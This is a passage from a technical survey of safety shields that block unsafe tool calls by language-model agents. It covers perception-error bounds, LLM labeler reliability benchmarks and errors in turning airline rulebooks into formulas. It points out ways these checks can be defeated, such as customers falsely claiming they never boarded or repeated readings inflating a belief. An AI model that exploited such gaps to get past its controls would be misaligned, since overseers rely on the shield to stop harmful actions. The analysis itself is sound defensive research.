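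The method needs a list of possible states but not their probabilities, because a strategy that is certain to avoid harm has to work in every possible state, however unlikely. For rules that only forbid something, the model may include extra transitions, as a classical shield's abstraction may. If the rule also requires the agent to reach a goal, the set of possible transitions must be exactly right. Carr and colleagues note that no shield can generally give the same hard guarantees on a weaker model. When they gave agents the list of possible states without the shield, the agents still made unsafe choices.

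A fallible labeler is a problem for a help desk because it never removes a state from the list of possible ones. If it can output *unflown* for a customer who has flown, then *flown* remains possible after any output, and the shield never permits a cancellation. But if a flight record shows that the first departure is next week, the customer can't have flown, and the shield can allow the cancellation at once. The method therefore suits evidence that rules out a state with certainty, which a language model's reading of an email doesn't do.

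There can also be many lists, since $n$ states give up to $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets to consider, which is 63 for the six-state booking but over a billion for 30 states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* splits the problem into parts, which also limits the size of these sets. *Towards Responsible AI* describes a related extension for observations that arrive late, as they would if the airline updated its boarding records only overnight.

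### Prediction sets

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, accept a small chance of error in exchange for a shorter list of possible states. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of answers. Examples with known answers determine how large the sets must be to contain the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The shield allows an action only if an ordinary shield would allow it in every state in the set. For a clear message, the set might contain only *flown*. For "I had to turn back at the airport", it might contain both *flown* and *unflown*, and the agent could then only wait or ask.

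The 95 percent target is an average over all messages, so a labeler can meet it while missing rare hazards. Suppose 4 percent of the customers who ask to cancel have already flown. A labeler that always returned the set containing only *unflown* would be right 96 percent of the time, which meets the target, but it would miss every hazard.

The coverage guarantee also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Scarbro and colleagues initially collect those data from an unshielded agent that acts at random, and they point out that a shielded agent ends up in different situations. They therefore don't claim the per-action safety guarantee they would like. They suggest collecting new data with the shielded agent, recalibrating and repeating, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

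The proven bound is for agents that perceive the state perfectly. If each allowed action carries a risk of at most $\lambda$, the agent starts in a safe state, and some action is always available, the chance of harm within $n$ steps is at most $1 - (1-\lambda)^n$. With a 10 percent risk per action and 30 steps, this bound is about 96 percent.

In their test, a small simulated robot stood in for an airplane following the center line of a taxiway. A neural network estimated the robot's position from camera images, choosing among 15 states. The conformal shield generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway than a shield that used only the network's single best guess. At 95 percent coverage, it also completed more runs. At 99 and 99.5 percent, the sets grew so large that the robot was very likely to get stuck, meaning that no action was safe in every state in the set, and it completed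 fewer runs than with the simpler shield.

### Weighing the possibilities

A set treats a remote possibility the same as a likely one. A belief, which assigns a probability to each state, keeps them apart. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, start with an ordinary shield and ask how probable it is that this shield would allow the action if it knew the true state:

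$$\phi_a(b) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,\chi(s,a)$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, and $\chi(s,a)$ is 1 if the ordinary shield allows action $a$ in that state and 0 if it doesn't. The new shield allows the action if $\phi_a(b)$ is at least a threshold $\beta$. For the airline clause, $\phi$ for a cancellation is the probability that the customer hasn't flown.

Say that 80 percent of customers who ask to cancel haven't flown. The labeler outputs *unflown* for 95 percent of those customers, but also for 10 percent of customers who have flown. Call the 10 percent the false-clear rate. When the labeler outputs *unflown*, Bayes' rule gives

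$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.76}{0.78} \approx 0.974$$

With a threshold of 0.95, the shield allows the cancellation.

But the 10 percent false-clear rate is an estimate. If the rate could be as high as 25 percent, the probability could be as low as $0.76/0.81 \approx 0.938$, and a cautious shield should block the call. The decision changes at a false-clear rate of 20 percent. It also depends on what share of the customers who ask to cancel haven't flown. If only half haven't, the probability is 0.905 even with a false-clear rate of 10 percent.

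Scarbro and Mangal handle uncertain error rates by replacing each rate with an interval. The shield then tracks a whole set $\mathcal{B}$ of beliefs, one for each combination of rates within the intervals, and allows an action only if the worst of them passes:

$$\inf_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \phi_a(b) \ge \beta$$

The intervals come from labeled examples by the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives valid confidence intervals for a proportion at any sample size. Suppose that a test on messages from 20 customers who had flown finds two misread as *unflown*. The 95 percent interval for the false-clear rate runs from about 1 to 32 percent, and the shield blocks the cancellation. Ten misreadings in 100 messages give the same estimate but a narrower interval, from about 5 to 18 percent. The worst-case probability is then 0.956, and the shield allows the call. (Both calculations keep the 95 percent figure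 for unflown customers fixed, whereas the full method would put an interval around that too.)

Confirming a very low error rate takes far more data. To get the upper end of the interval below 0.1 percent, a tester would need about 3,700 hazardous messages with no misses. A shield with many propositions needs more messages for each one, because the method divides the permitted chance of an interval missing the true rate among all the rates it estimates.

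### What the interval method guarantees

The guarantee contains two probabilities, one inside the other:

$$\Pr_{D}\big[\,\Pr[\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}] \ge (\beta\gamma)^H\,\big] \ge \lambda$$

The outer probability is over the labeled data $D$. With probability at least $\lambda$, which the designer chooses and which is unrelated to the risk limit above, the data yield intervals that contain all the true error rates. If they do, the inner statement holds, so an agent that starts in a safe state and takes only allowed actions stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$. Here $\gamma$ is the probability that an action stays safe for one step, given that the ordinary shield would allow it in the true state. In the airline example, $\gamma$ can be 1 because a cancellation takes effect immediately.

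The exponent weakens the guarantee quickly. With $\beta = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$, the bound for 50 steps is about 8 percent. Raising it to 95 percent would require a $\beta$ of about 0.999. In the worked example, the cancellation would pass that threshold only if the false-clear rate were below about 0.4 percent.

This is partly an artifact of the proof, which includes a factor of $\beta$ for every step. Many of a help-desk agent's steps, such as looking up a reservation, are safe in any state, so they can't add risk. Counting only the risky calls would give a much better figure for most conversations, but an agent that processes refunds all day would still end up with almost no guarantee.

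### Four case studies

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield in four simulations. In TaxiNet an airplane follows a runway's center line, in Obstacle a robot crosses a grid, in CartPole a cart balances a pole, and in Refuel a robot must avoid obstacles without running out of fuel. They compared their shield with the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues and with a single-belief shield, which uses the estimated error rates as if they were exact. Each entry in the table gives the percentages of 200 runs that failed, got stuck and finished safely. Every shield runs at the threshold that gave it the fewest failures.

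| Simulation | States / observations | Interval shield | Single-belief shield | Support-based shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 / 16 | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 9 / 91 / 0 |
| Obstacle | 50 / 3 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1 / 99 / 0 |
| CartPole | 82 / 82 | too slow | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
| Refuel | 344 / 29 | too slow | 0 / 84 / 16 | too slow |

In CartPole, one observation nearly identifies the state, and the simplest methods do as well as any. Safety is harder to achieve elsewhere. In Obstacle, the interval shield cut failures from 16 to 5.5 percent, but the agent finished fewer than half as many runs as it did with the single-belief shield. In TaxiNet, a quarter of runs still failed with the interval shield. Scarbro and Mangal attribute this to the camera, which leaves several positions plausible after each image. A shield can block actions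 when the position is uncertain, but it can't provide the information needed to resolve the uncertainty.

The support-based shield finished no runs in TaxiNet or Obstacle. In TaxiNet, for every set of possible states, it had no strategy that was certain to be safe. A fallible labeler would cause the same problem at the help desk.

The ranking changes if the designer picks thresholds to maximize safe completions instead. The single-belief shield then finished 63 percent of TaxiNet runs safely, against 53 percent for the interval shield. In Refuel, a shield that used only the latest observation finished 97 percent of runs safely and failed in the other 3 percent. In a separate TaxiNet comparison with different camera data, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 percent of runs at its most cautious setting and got stuck in 85.5 percent. At its most permissive setting, it never got stuck but failed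 in 75 percent.

The formal bounds were far below the observed results. At $\beta = 0.95$, the bound for 20 steps of TaxiNet was 36 percent, while 66 percent of runs avoided failure. For 25 steps of Obstacle, the bound was 28 percent, while 94 percent of runs avoided failure.

Computation limits the method too. The number of corners in the exact set of possible beliefs can grow exponentially as observations accumulate. The interval shield therefore tracks a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the exact one, with only a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each state. Computing each limit requires solving an optimization problem at every step. The interval shield took 83 milliseconds per decision in TaxiNet, compared with 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield, and was impractical with 82 states. A faster version samples beliefs instead of enclosing them all. It ran on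 all four simulations, but it can miss the worst case, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### From camera images to emails

None of these experiments used text, so how far the methods carry over is a matter of inference from their assumptions.

The need for a finite list of states is perhaps a smaller obstacle than it looks, because a rule that depends on one uncertain fact needs only a two-state belief, which takes one line of arithmetic to update. Tracking every state would be much harder, since the predicates of Yu and colleagues would allow billions of combinations and the interval shield couldn't handle 82 states. The number of states also becomes a problem when a rule combines several uncertain facts that depend on one another. Situations that aren't on the list are a harder problem. If a customer boarded and the plane then returned to the gate, the labeler must still pick *flown*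 or *unflown*, and the error rates will reflect whichever answer the people who labeled the test messages preferred.

Error rates for text are also less stable. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of change after testing. In control-based shift, the agent behaves differently and so visits different states, but each state still produces the same observations with the same probabilities. Their method still works in this case because it estimates error rates separately for each state. In deployment shift, those probabilities change, and the method works only if they stay within the intervals. A help desk would regularly see deployment shift, such as when it opened to customers in another country or the supplier updated the model behind the labeler. The operator could widen the intervals to allow for this, but in the worked example, the labeler's output can no longer justify a cancellation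 once the upper end of the interval for the false-clear rate passes 20 percent.

The two kinds of shift are also harder to separate in conversation. When an airplane steers left, its position changes, but a given position still produces the same sort of image. An agent's question, however, affects what a customer in a given state will write. "Have you flown any part of this trip?" will mostly get a yes or a no, while "How can I help?" may get a story about what happened in Denver. A new agent, or even just a new prompt, can therefore change the labeler's error rates even if the customers are the same. A designer could limit the damage by fixing the wording of the important questions and measuring errors separately for each.

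Customers may also have an incentive to misreport. If the agent explains that it can't cancel flown trips, more customers who have flown will write "I never boarded". If all of them did and the labeler accepted the claim, the false-clear rate would be 100 percent. The probability that a customer cleared by the labeler hasn't flown would then be $0.76/0.96 \approx 0.79$, slightly lower than the 0.80 before anyone read the message. Error rates measured on honest customers' messages would not reveal this problem.

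The belief update also assumes that each reading is new evidence. Suppose that the shield blocks a cancellation at a probability of 0.938 and the labeler reads the same email again. If the shield counts a second *unflown* as new evidence, the probability rises to 0.983 and the cancellation passes, even though the second reading added no information. Letting the error rates vary within their intervals from step to step, as Scarbro and Mangal do, doesn't prevent this. Once the labeler has misread an email, its chance of misreading the same email again may be close to 100 percent, far above an interval that ends at 25 percent.

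Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck agent could take another reading, stop, or alert a human operator. A moving robot gets a new image when it takes another reading, but a help-desk agent would have to consult a source whose errors have a different cause, such as the airline's boarding records.

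## How reliably language models read the facts a shield needs

The guarantees for shields with imperfect perception take the labeler's error rates as an input. For the airline clause, the most important error rate is the false-clear rate (flown customers labeled *unflown*). Researchers have mostly measured related quantities instead. Some report a labeler's average accuracy over many propositions, others report how often agents succeed when their shield depends on a labeler, and others test whether models can track facts or apply rules without a shield.

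### Auditing agents' logs

Alamdari and colleagues compared several ways of finding rule violations in logs of language-model agents acting in three text environments. IPC-Trucks is a logistics puzzle from a planning competition, here with one truck, 20 packages and 27 rules, such as delivering package 3 before package 2. TextWorld is a text game about cooking a meal, and one of its four rules requires the agent to cut something within four steps of taking the knife. ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments, and its five rules include measuring a substance's temperature before putting it in a box. The researchers gave several language models the tasks and told them to follow the rules, but the models sometimes broke them.

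The researchers determined which steps broke a rule by running their monitor on perfect labels, which a program computed from the environment's true state. They tested four auditing methods over 40 runs. The simplest gave a language model the whole log and the rules in English and asked it to mark each action as compliant or not. The second added one to three examples of compliance and violation for each rule. The third also listed the propositions that were true at each step and told the model to treat them as ground truth. The fourth used the language model only to produce the labels and used the monitor to judge compliance.

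The score was F1, which combines the share of reported events that are real with the share of real events that the method reports. The labeler with the monitor scored highest in all three environments, and even small models used as labelers beat the largest models judging the log directly. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably raise their scores, so they probably struggled mainly with working out what a sequence of facts meant under rules about order and timing, rather than with recognizing single facts.

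The comparison somewhat favors the monitor. The ground truth comes from the same monitor, so the last method can only make mistakes through its labels. A judge can also lose points for timing alone, for instance by reporting the unused knife when the agent took it instead of four steps later. The models date from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the strongest), so the size of the gap may have changed since.

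*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system with the same design called TemporalGuard. It turns the messages of a conversation into propositions and checks them against rules about the past.

### What the labeling accuracy hides

Alamdari and colleagues also measured how often six of the models labeled propositions correctly. In ScienceWorld, all six were right 98 or 99 percent of the time. In TextWorld, five did equally well, and the smallest, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, reached 87 percent. In IPC-Trucks, all six scored between 77 and 79 percent.

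A small model and Gemini 2.5 Pro do equally badly in IPC-Trucks, which is odd and suggests a shared cause. The cause may be the labeler's prompt, which asks whether an action satisfies a proposition. Several of the truck rules depend on whether a storage area is free, which the text of one action doesn't reveal. The labeler would need a record of every earlier loading and unloading. If this is the cause, a better model would help little, while a short program that tracked which areas were occupied would fix most of the errors.

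Even at 98 percent accuracy, a log of 30 steps with five propositions at each step would contain about three errors in 150 readings. Whether those errors matter depends on which readings are wrong. In IPC-Trucks, the monitor outscored the judges even though about a fifth of its labels were wrong, so either many of those errors must have been harmless or the judges must have been very poor.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) calculates how little an agreement score constrains where a labeler's errors fall. It examines the use of language models to label online comments as toxic in research on whether toxicity rises deeper in a reply thread. If a model flags as many comments as the human labels do and agrees with them at a kappa of 0.9 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect), its labels on one large collection of comments could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per reply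 level to a rise of 1.65, depending on which comments it got wrong. Similarly, a labeler's accuracy can be high even if most of its errors fall on flown bookings.

### Judging order in artificial logs

To find out why the judges failed, Alamdari and colleagues generated logs in which the labels were obvious from the words. Each log listed random events, and each event had an animal, a shape, a color and a number, as in "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer." Because the attributes were random, a model couldn't predict one event from another, as it might predict a payment from an invoice. The model only had to say whether the whole log satisfied a constraint. Half of the logs did, so guessing would be right half the time.

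The simple constraint was that event $A$ occurs and event $B$ occurs at some later step:

$$\mathbf{F}(A \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,B)$$

where $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". The complex constraint was a tree of such sequences. For example, a toucan must appear, then a crane or a pelican, then one of two further animals that depend on the previous choice, and so on. The tree has 16 paths, all ending in the same event, and the log satisfies the constraint if it contains any one of them in order.

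The researchers made the task harder in three ways:

| What they varied | Simple constraint | Complex constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models declined from a gap of about 10 and fell almost to chance; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models declined; smaller models fell to chance |
| Number of constraints to judge at once, from 1 to 20 | Smaller models declined notably | Frontier models declined too |
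| Number of entities described at each step | Smaller models declined; frontier models held up | Frontier models declined too |

A rule such as "look up the booking before cancelling it" is about as simple as the easy constraint, so a strong model could probably judge it over a long conversation. Models have more trouble when several conditions interlock, as they do in real rulebooks. Seven constraint patterns were tested in everyday English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula attached, but none of the three formats reliably improved accuracy across models and patterns.

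The experiments don't fully separate the possible causes of a drop in accuracy. Logs with wider gaps were also longer, so either could be the cause. In the test of several complex constraints, the average gap also varied, with about 23 steps for one constraint, 117 for five and 40 for twenty. The researchers gave the models no tools. A model that could write and run a short program would presumably find most of these tasks easy, but that would be another way of using a deterministic program to check the rule.

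### Tracking state through long text

Two benchmarks from 2026 support the view that models find it harder to track changes than to find facts. One of them, *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and Renda, 2026), tested 30 models on recall, where the answer appears in the text, and on state tracking, where the model has to apply a series of changes to a starting state. The inputs ranged from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Models with nearly perfect recall differed widely in state tracking, and their accuracy fell much more steeply in state tracking than in recall as the input grew.

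*AgentLongBench* (2026) tested models on records of agents interacting with an environment and found that accuracy dropped sharply in longer episodes. Length alone did not explain the drop. The models had difficulty updating discrete states over many steps, and they did worse when the answer lay in dense tool logs, even at the same total length.

In the airline example, recall would be finding the message in which the customer mentions Denver, and state tracking would be knowing which flights remain after two changes and a partial refund. A designer can leave state tracking to a program and have the model label one message at a time. But the model still needs at least the previous few messages, because "Yes, that one" could be agreement to a cancellation or the answer to a question about seats. The right amount of context is therefore a compromise, and neither benchmark tests models that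 read only part of a conversation.

### What a bad labeler does to a shield

Anand and colleagues measured the effect of labeling errors on a working shield by swapping the labeler in their own, MENTOR, and leaving everything else the same. They ran the test in two domains. Sneaky Sasquatch has 43 tasks in which the agent treats patients, for instance by giving a suitable food to one who lacks magnesium. The other has 57 tasks adapted from the retail part of Barres and colleagues' benchmark. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3 and Gemma 4, served as agents. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it.)

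The table gives Pass^3, the probability (in percent) that three independent attempts at a task all succeed. The standard errors range from about 2 to 7 percentage points.

| Labeler | Sasquatch, Qwen3 agent | Sasquatch, Gemma 4 agent | Retail, Qwen3 agent | Retail, Gemma 4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 79 | 35 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70 | 62 | 39 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 68 | 60 | 44 | 28 |
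| Gemma 4 | 7 | 7 | 42 | 28 |
| gpt-oss | 2 | 7 | 35 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2 | 5 | 44 | 28 |
| Qwen3 | 5 | 7 | 35 | 26 |
| Qwen3.6 | 2 | 9 | 40 | 25 |

In Sneaky Sasquatch, success ranged from 2 to 80 percent depending on the labeler, with the same agent, rules and monitor. In retail, the choice of labeler made hardly any difference.

In Sneaky Sasquatch, shields with untuned open-weight labelers all left the agents much worse off than no shield. For unshielded agents, Anand and colleagues report Pass^5 instead of Pass^3, and their main results put it at 33 percent for Qwen3 and 23 percent for Gemma 4. The unshielded Pass^3 must be at least as high, because an agent can't succeed in all five attempts more often than in all three.

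The paper's figures for unshielded agents vary, however. In the comparison for the fine-tuned labeler, the same two agents score 44 and 42 percent on the same 43 tasks. In the Operations domain, the Qwen3 agent scores 45 percent in one place and 28 percent in the other. The conclusion about bad labelers holds with either set of figures, but a ten-point difference between two good labelers means little when the unshielded score can vary by more than that.

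In retail, the shield helped the Qwen3 agent with every labeler. Without the shield, the agent succeeded on 31 percent of single attempts, so its Pass^3 could be at most 31 percent. With the shield, its Pass^3 was at least 35 percent. For Gemma 4, the same reasoning puts the unshielded Pass^3 between 16 and 35 percent, so the shielded results of 25 to 33 percent don't show whether the shield helped.

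It is unclear why bad labels did little harm in retail. The labeler didn't have less to read there, since labeling with GPT-4.1 cost about 1.2 cents per retail task and about a third of a cent per Sneaky Sasquatch task. Perhaps the retail rules rely mostly on structured tool results, so labels affect few verdicts. In Sneaky Sasquatch, a single wrong label might ruin a task. For example, if the labeler misreads the opening request, the shield could require treatment for the wrong condition.

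These results don't show how dangerous the errors were. A run counts as a failure whether the shield let a violation through or blocked correct calls until the agent ran out of attempts.

Among good labelers, a larger model was not reliably better. The shield had a higher Pass^5 with GPT-4.1 mini than with GPT-4.1 in nine of 16 comparisons across four domains and four agents.

### Training a small labeler

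The fine-tuned labeler in the table has only 4 billion parameters. Anand and colleagues trained it to reproduce GPT-4.1's labels, using about 6,700 examples from earlier runs, 441 paraphrases, and 3,133 texts from 48 invented domains. To check that it would work on unfamiliar material, they left one family of domains out of training and tested on that family. The labeler they tested in Sneaky Sasquatch had therefore seen no examples from that domain.

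Replacing GPT-4.1 with the small model as the labeler raised Pass^5 in seven of 16 combinations of domain and agent, lowered it in seven, and left it unchanged in two. The largest drop was in Sneaky Sasquatch, where the Gemma 4 agent's Pass^5 fell from 79 to 58 percent.

The untuned models probably failed because they lacked the labeling conventions, such as when to output no label or how to fill in a field that the request leaves open, rather than because they couldn't understand the text. Qwen3.6, with 27 billion parameters, was a very poor labeler in Sneaky Sasquatch, yet as an unshielded agent it completed 67 percent of single attempts there. A much smaller model labeled well after training on other domains, which could have taught it the labeling format and conventions but no facts about Sneaky Sasquatch.

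The training data also give a small measure of how stable GPT-4.1's labels are under paraphrase. The researchers had another model paraphrase 160 real examples three times each. GPT-4.1 gave 441 of the paraphrases the original label and the other 39, about 8 percent, a different one. Some of those 39 may have changed the meaning, but probably not all of them. The researchers discarded them, so the small labeler was never trained on the wordings that changed GPT-4.1's label.

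### Knowing a fact and applying a rule to it

*Before You Continue* (2026) introduces TASC, a benchmark that tests whether chat assistants act on facts they can work out. In one conversation, a patient is due to have a tooth pulled under sedation at 11:30. The assistant has already explained that the patient must stop drinking, even water, two hours before. At 10:05, the patient asks whether to finish a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. The assistant should say not to drink it, because the cutoff was 9:30. Kimi K3, one of the 13 models tested, recommended steady sips.

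The main set has 3,418 inputs about everyday matters such as medication, food storage and drying paint. When the researchers asked directly how much time had passed or remained, the models were right 92.4 percent of the time, and ten of the 13 models exceeded 95 percent. When the user simply made a request that broke the rule, the models noticed in only 30.5 percent of cases. When the action was allowed, they wrongly warned the user in about 2 percent of cases.

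Every model received both versions of a smaller set of 33 scenarios. Models still missed the violation in 62.1 percent of the cases where they calculated the time correctly. Stating the elapsed time in the model's instructions raised the share of violations caught from 33.2 to 62.6 percent. Having the right facts did not guarantee the right verdict, which Alamdari and colleagues also saw when they gave judges correct labels.

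Claude Opus 5 caught all 33 violations in the smaller set with no false alarms. In the main set it caught 84.9 percent, while no other model reached 50 percent, but it also had the highest false-alarm rate, at 7 percent. The researchers chose inputs partly for how well they separated the models, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The scoring is also imperfect, since language models did most of it and a human annotator agreed with their labels on a sample of the main set at a kappa of only 0.53.

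The direct question is the relevant one for shields, because a labeler answers questions such as "Has this customer flown?" and a program applies the rule. TASC supports dividing the work this way. It is weaker evidence about guard models, because nobody told the assistants to look for violations, which is a guard model's whole job. The 30.5 percent figure is better evidence about agents that must remember a rule while doing something else.

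*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ability called prospective memory, which is acting on an earlier constraint without a reminder. More reasoning improved it significantly, but models could overdo it and always remind the user. A shield built on such a model would catch more hazards by blocking more calls, including legitimate ones.

In TASC, the share of violations caught fell from 36.1 to 18.6 percent when the model had the time of the event and the current time but no timestamps on individual messages, even though the information was sufficient in both cases. A help desk might therefore benefit from putting the flight dates next to the message to be labeled, instead of in a record further up. When the timing information was missing altogether, the models' output included a request for it in only 3.7 percent of cases, so a labeler probably needs an explicit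 "unknown" option and examples of when to use it.

### Learning the states from data

Naming propositions in advance is laborious, so one could try to learn the states from records of past runs. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026) does this to predict when an agent will fail. It sorts each step of a run into one of 16 or 32 learned categories, then builds an automaton from the sequences that puts histories with similar risks of failure in the same state. The automata have an average of 5 to 32 states, depending on the benchmark.

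Such states can omit information needed to apply a safety rule. The researchers took one state from an automaton learned for Barres and colleagues' benchmark and applied a rule that the agent must read something between any two changes it makes. The agent was free to make a change in 283 visits to that state, still had to read something first in 53, and had already broken the rule in 69. The estimated risk of failure within three steps was 9.8, 15.8 and 30.8 percent respectively. A shield that used only the learned state would have treated all three cases alike.

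The rule can restore the distinction, and adding it improved the automaton's predictions. Someone still has to write the rule and label each step as a read or a change. Learned states may be useful for warnings, but they don't remove the need for labels.

When asked to estimate risk directly, without examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked unfinished runs by risk no better than a simple statistical detector of unusual activity. This tests forecasting, though, so a model could do poorly even if it read every fact correctly.

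### Larger vocabularies and real customers

The good labeling results come from small, fixed vocabularies. Anand and colleagues' labeler picks from a short list for each tool output, and Alamdari and colleagues used four or five rules in the two environments where labeling went well. Alamdari and colleagues also tested more propositions per step, but with judges rather than labelers. So we don't know how labeling accuracy would change for a bank or hospital with hundreds of propositions, many of them nearly alike. For example, "the customer asked about cancelling" is easy to confuse with "the customer agreed to cancel", but only the second permits the cancellation call.

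The text was also mostly free of false claims, because games and simulated tools aren't designed to mislead a labeler. In three TASC scenarios, however, the user wrongly says that a waiting period is over. When asked directly, the models still got the time right in 79.5 percent of 39 answers, compared with 85 percent across all 33 scenarios. This is mildly encouraging, but the sample is small, and the conversations contained timestamps that contradicted the user. There may be no such evidence when a customer falsely writes "I never boarded."

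Indirect wording has also had little testing. In TASC, replacing a timestamp with a phrase such as "Slept the night through, had breakfast" lowered the share of violations caught from 46.9 to 41.4 percent on 39 matched pairs in English. Anand and colleagues' experiments avoid the problem because the agent never talks to a customer. Their labeler read an opening request and tool outputs, but no replies from someone trying to get a refund. The paper states that MENTOR isn't applicable where an agent has to interact with people.

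## How reliably written rules become formal ones

Even with a labeler that never errs, a shield enforces the wrong rule if its formula differs in meaning from the rulebook. This can easily happen even with the airline clause about flown segments, $\mathbf{G}(\textit{flown} \rightarrow \neg\,\textit{cancel})$. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, formalize the same clause for a system that blocks tool calls, and their version is about checking. Every cancellation $c$ must follow some check $d$ of the same booking that found no flown segments:

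$$\forall c\; \exists d\colon\; d \prec c \;\wedge\; \text{booking}(d) = \text{booking}(c) \;\wedge\; \text{result}(d) = \textit{unflown}$$

where $d \prec c$ means that $d$ happened before $c$. Both formulas look like reasonable translations, but they disagree on some runs:

| Run | "Never once flown" | "Only after a check" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checks the booking on Monday, the customer flies on Tuesday, and the agent cancels on Wednesday | Blocks | Allows |
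| The agent cancels an unflown booking without checking it | Allows | Blocks |

The rulebook forbids the Wednesday cancellation, so the second formula is wrong about that run. But it is more practical, because the shield can evaluate it from the log of tool calls, while evaluating the first formula requires the booking's status at the moment of cancellation. The difference between the formulas will rarely matter in a short conversation, but it could in an email thread that lasts a week.

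He and colleagues' specification also has a more obvious omission. The printed formula allows a cancellation if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance. It leaves out the health or weather reason that an insured customer also needs, although a sample plan elsewhere in the paper includes it. Suppose a customer bought an insured economy ticket last week and now writes, "My plans have changed." The formula would allow a cancellation that the rulebook forbids. Because He and colleagues measure conformance against their formulas, they would count this run as breaking no rule.

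Mistranslations can also make a rule too strict. Yu and colleagues' compiler, for example, extended the ban on changing basic-economy flights to cabin changes. The formula for the same rule from He and colleagues is too lenient, because it exempts any call that changes the cabin, even one that also changes the flights. Sometimes a single mistake makes rules too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Anand and colleagues point out that if the rules for business trips don't track each route separately, one distance check allows every booking, but one short route also bans flights on all routes.

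### How often a translation keeps its meaning

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) calls specification the bottleneck of the field. Its main evidence is that only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into a planning language were correct in meaning. Both numbers come from one benchmark, which *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced to test translation into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem file lists the objects, what is true at the start and what should be true at the end, and a conventional program then searches for a plan.

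One goal can be written correctly in PDDL in many ways, so comparing the text of two files would reject good answers. Zuo and colleagues instead turn each file into a graph of objects and facts. They add to the goal any fact that must hold whenever the goal does, then test whether renaming the objects in one graph gives the other. For example, if the task description asks for a tower of three blocks without saying which, a tower of any three is correct.

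A planner could read 96.1 percent of the files produced by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and solve 94.4 percent, but only 24.8 percent described the right problem. The 34.2 percent in the survey is for the best fine-tuned model. About 70 percent of GPT-4o's files would therefore have yielded a plan for the wrong problem, without any error message. A shield can also fail without an error message, because a well-formed formula compiles and blocks calls whether or not it matches the rulebook.

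These percentages are a poor estimate of how often a current model would mistranslate an airline rule. Models have improved a great deal since 2024. The benchmark also covers only three toy domains (stacking blocks, a robot that carries balls between rooms, and robots that paint floor tiles) and requires descriptions of situations, not safety rules. An answer counts as correct only if every fact in it is right, and more than half of the block-stacking problems contain 41 to 60 facts. If a model got each fact right 97.2 percent of the time, independently, it would get only 24 percent of 50-fact problems completely right, but 87 percent of five-fact ones. Rules are usually short, but they are harder in another respect, because a rulebook leaves things unstated that a list of blocks would include.

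For LTL, Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write well-formed formulas more than 90 percent of the time. They found no study of open-ended tasks in which models got the meaning wrong less than 10 percent of the time. The 90 percent figure comes from papers on translating requirements in general, with no agent involved, so even this evidence is indirect.

### Models that test each other's translations

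A company that translates its own rulebook has no correct formula to compare the result with. Anand and colleagues instead check the translation by looking for disagreement between models. Their process runs once for each manual and has three roles, and Claude Opus 5 plays all of them in the main experiments. A translator reads the manual and the list of tools and writes the specification. An evaluator reads the manual, invents sequences of tool calls and results, and labels each one compliant or not. A deterministic program runs the specification on these sequences and reports every case where the result differs from the evaluator's label.

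The translator can revise the specification or contest the label with a reason drawn from the manual. An orchestrator settles any remaining disagreement. The process stops when the specification matches the labels or after a fixed number of rounds. Each rule keeps a link to the sentence it came from, which would help someone audit the result.

Anand and colleagues say that agreement is some evidence of consistency but does not show whether the specification captures every requirement. An error like the missing insurance condition could go undetected in two ways. The evaluator might never invent a case with an insured customer and an ineligible reason. The airline's cancellation rules depend on at least six yes-or-no facts (flown, recent, cancelled by the airline, business class, insured, eligible reason), which gives at least 64 combinations, and a modest set of test cases may miss the relevant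 one. Or the evaluator might invent the case but label it compliant because it misread the sentence the same way the translator did, which is fairly likely when the same model plays both roles. More rounds would not help then, since there would be no disagreement to resolve.

To see how much the choice of translator matters, the researchers had several models write the specification and kept the rest of the shield the same. The table gives Pass^3 in percent for three agents in retail and in Operations, which includes tasks such as installing software safely. Standard errors are between 4 and 7 points.

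| Translator | Operations, Llama 3.1 | Operations, Qwen3 | Operations, Gemma 4 | Retail, Llama 3.1 | Retail, Qwen3 | Retail, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38 | 64 | 75 | 28 | 39 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet | 9 | 34 | 68 | 25 | 46 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47 | 68 | 79 | 9 | 39 | 35 |

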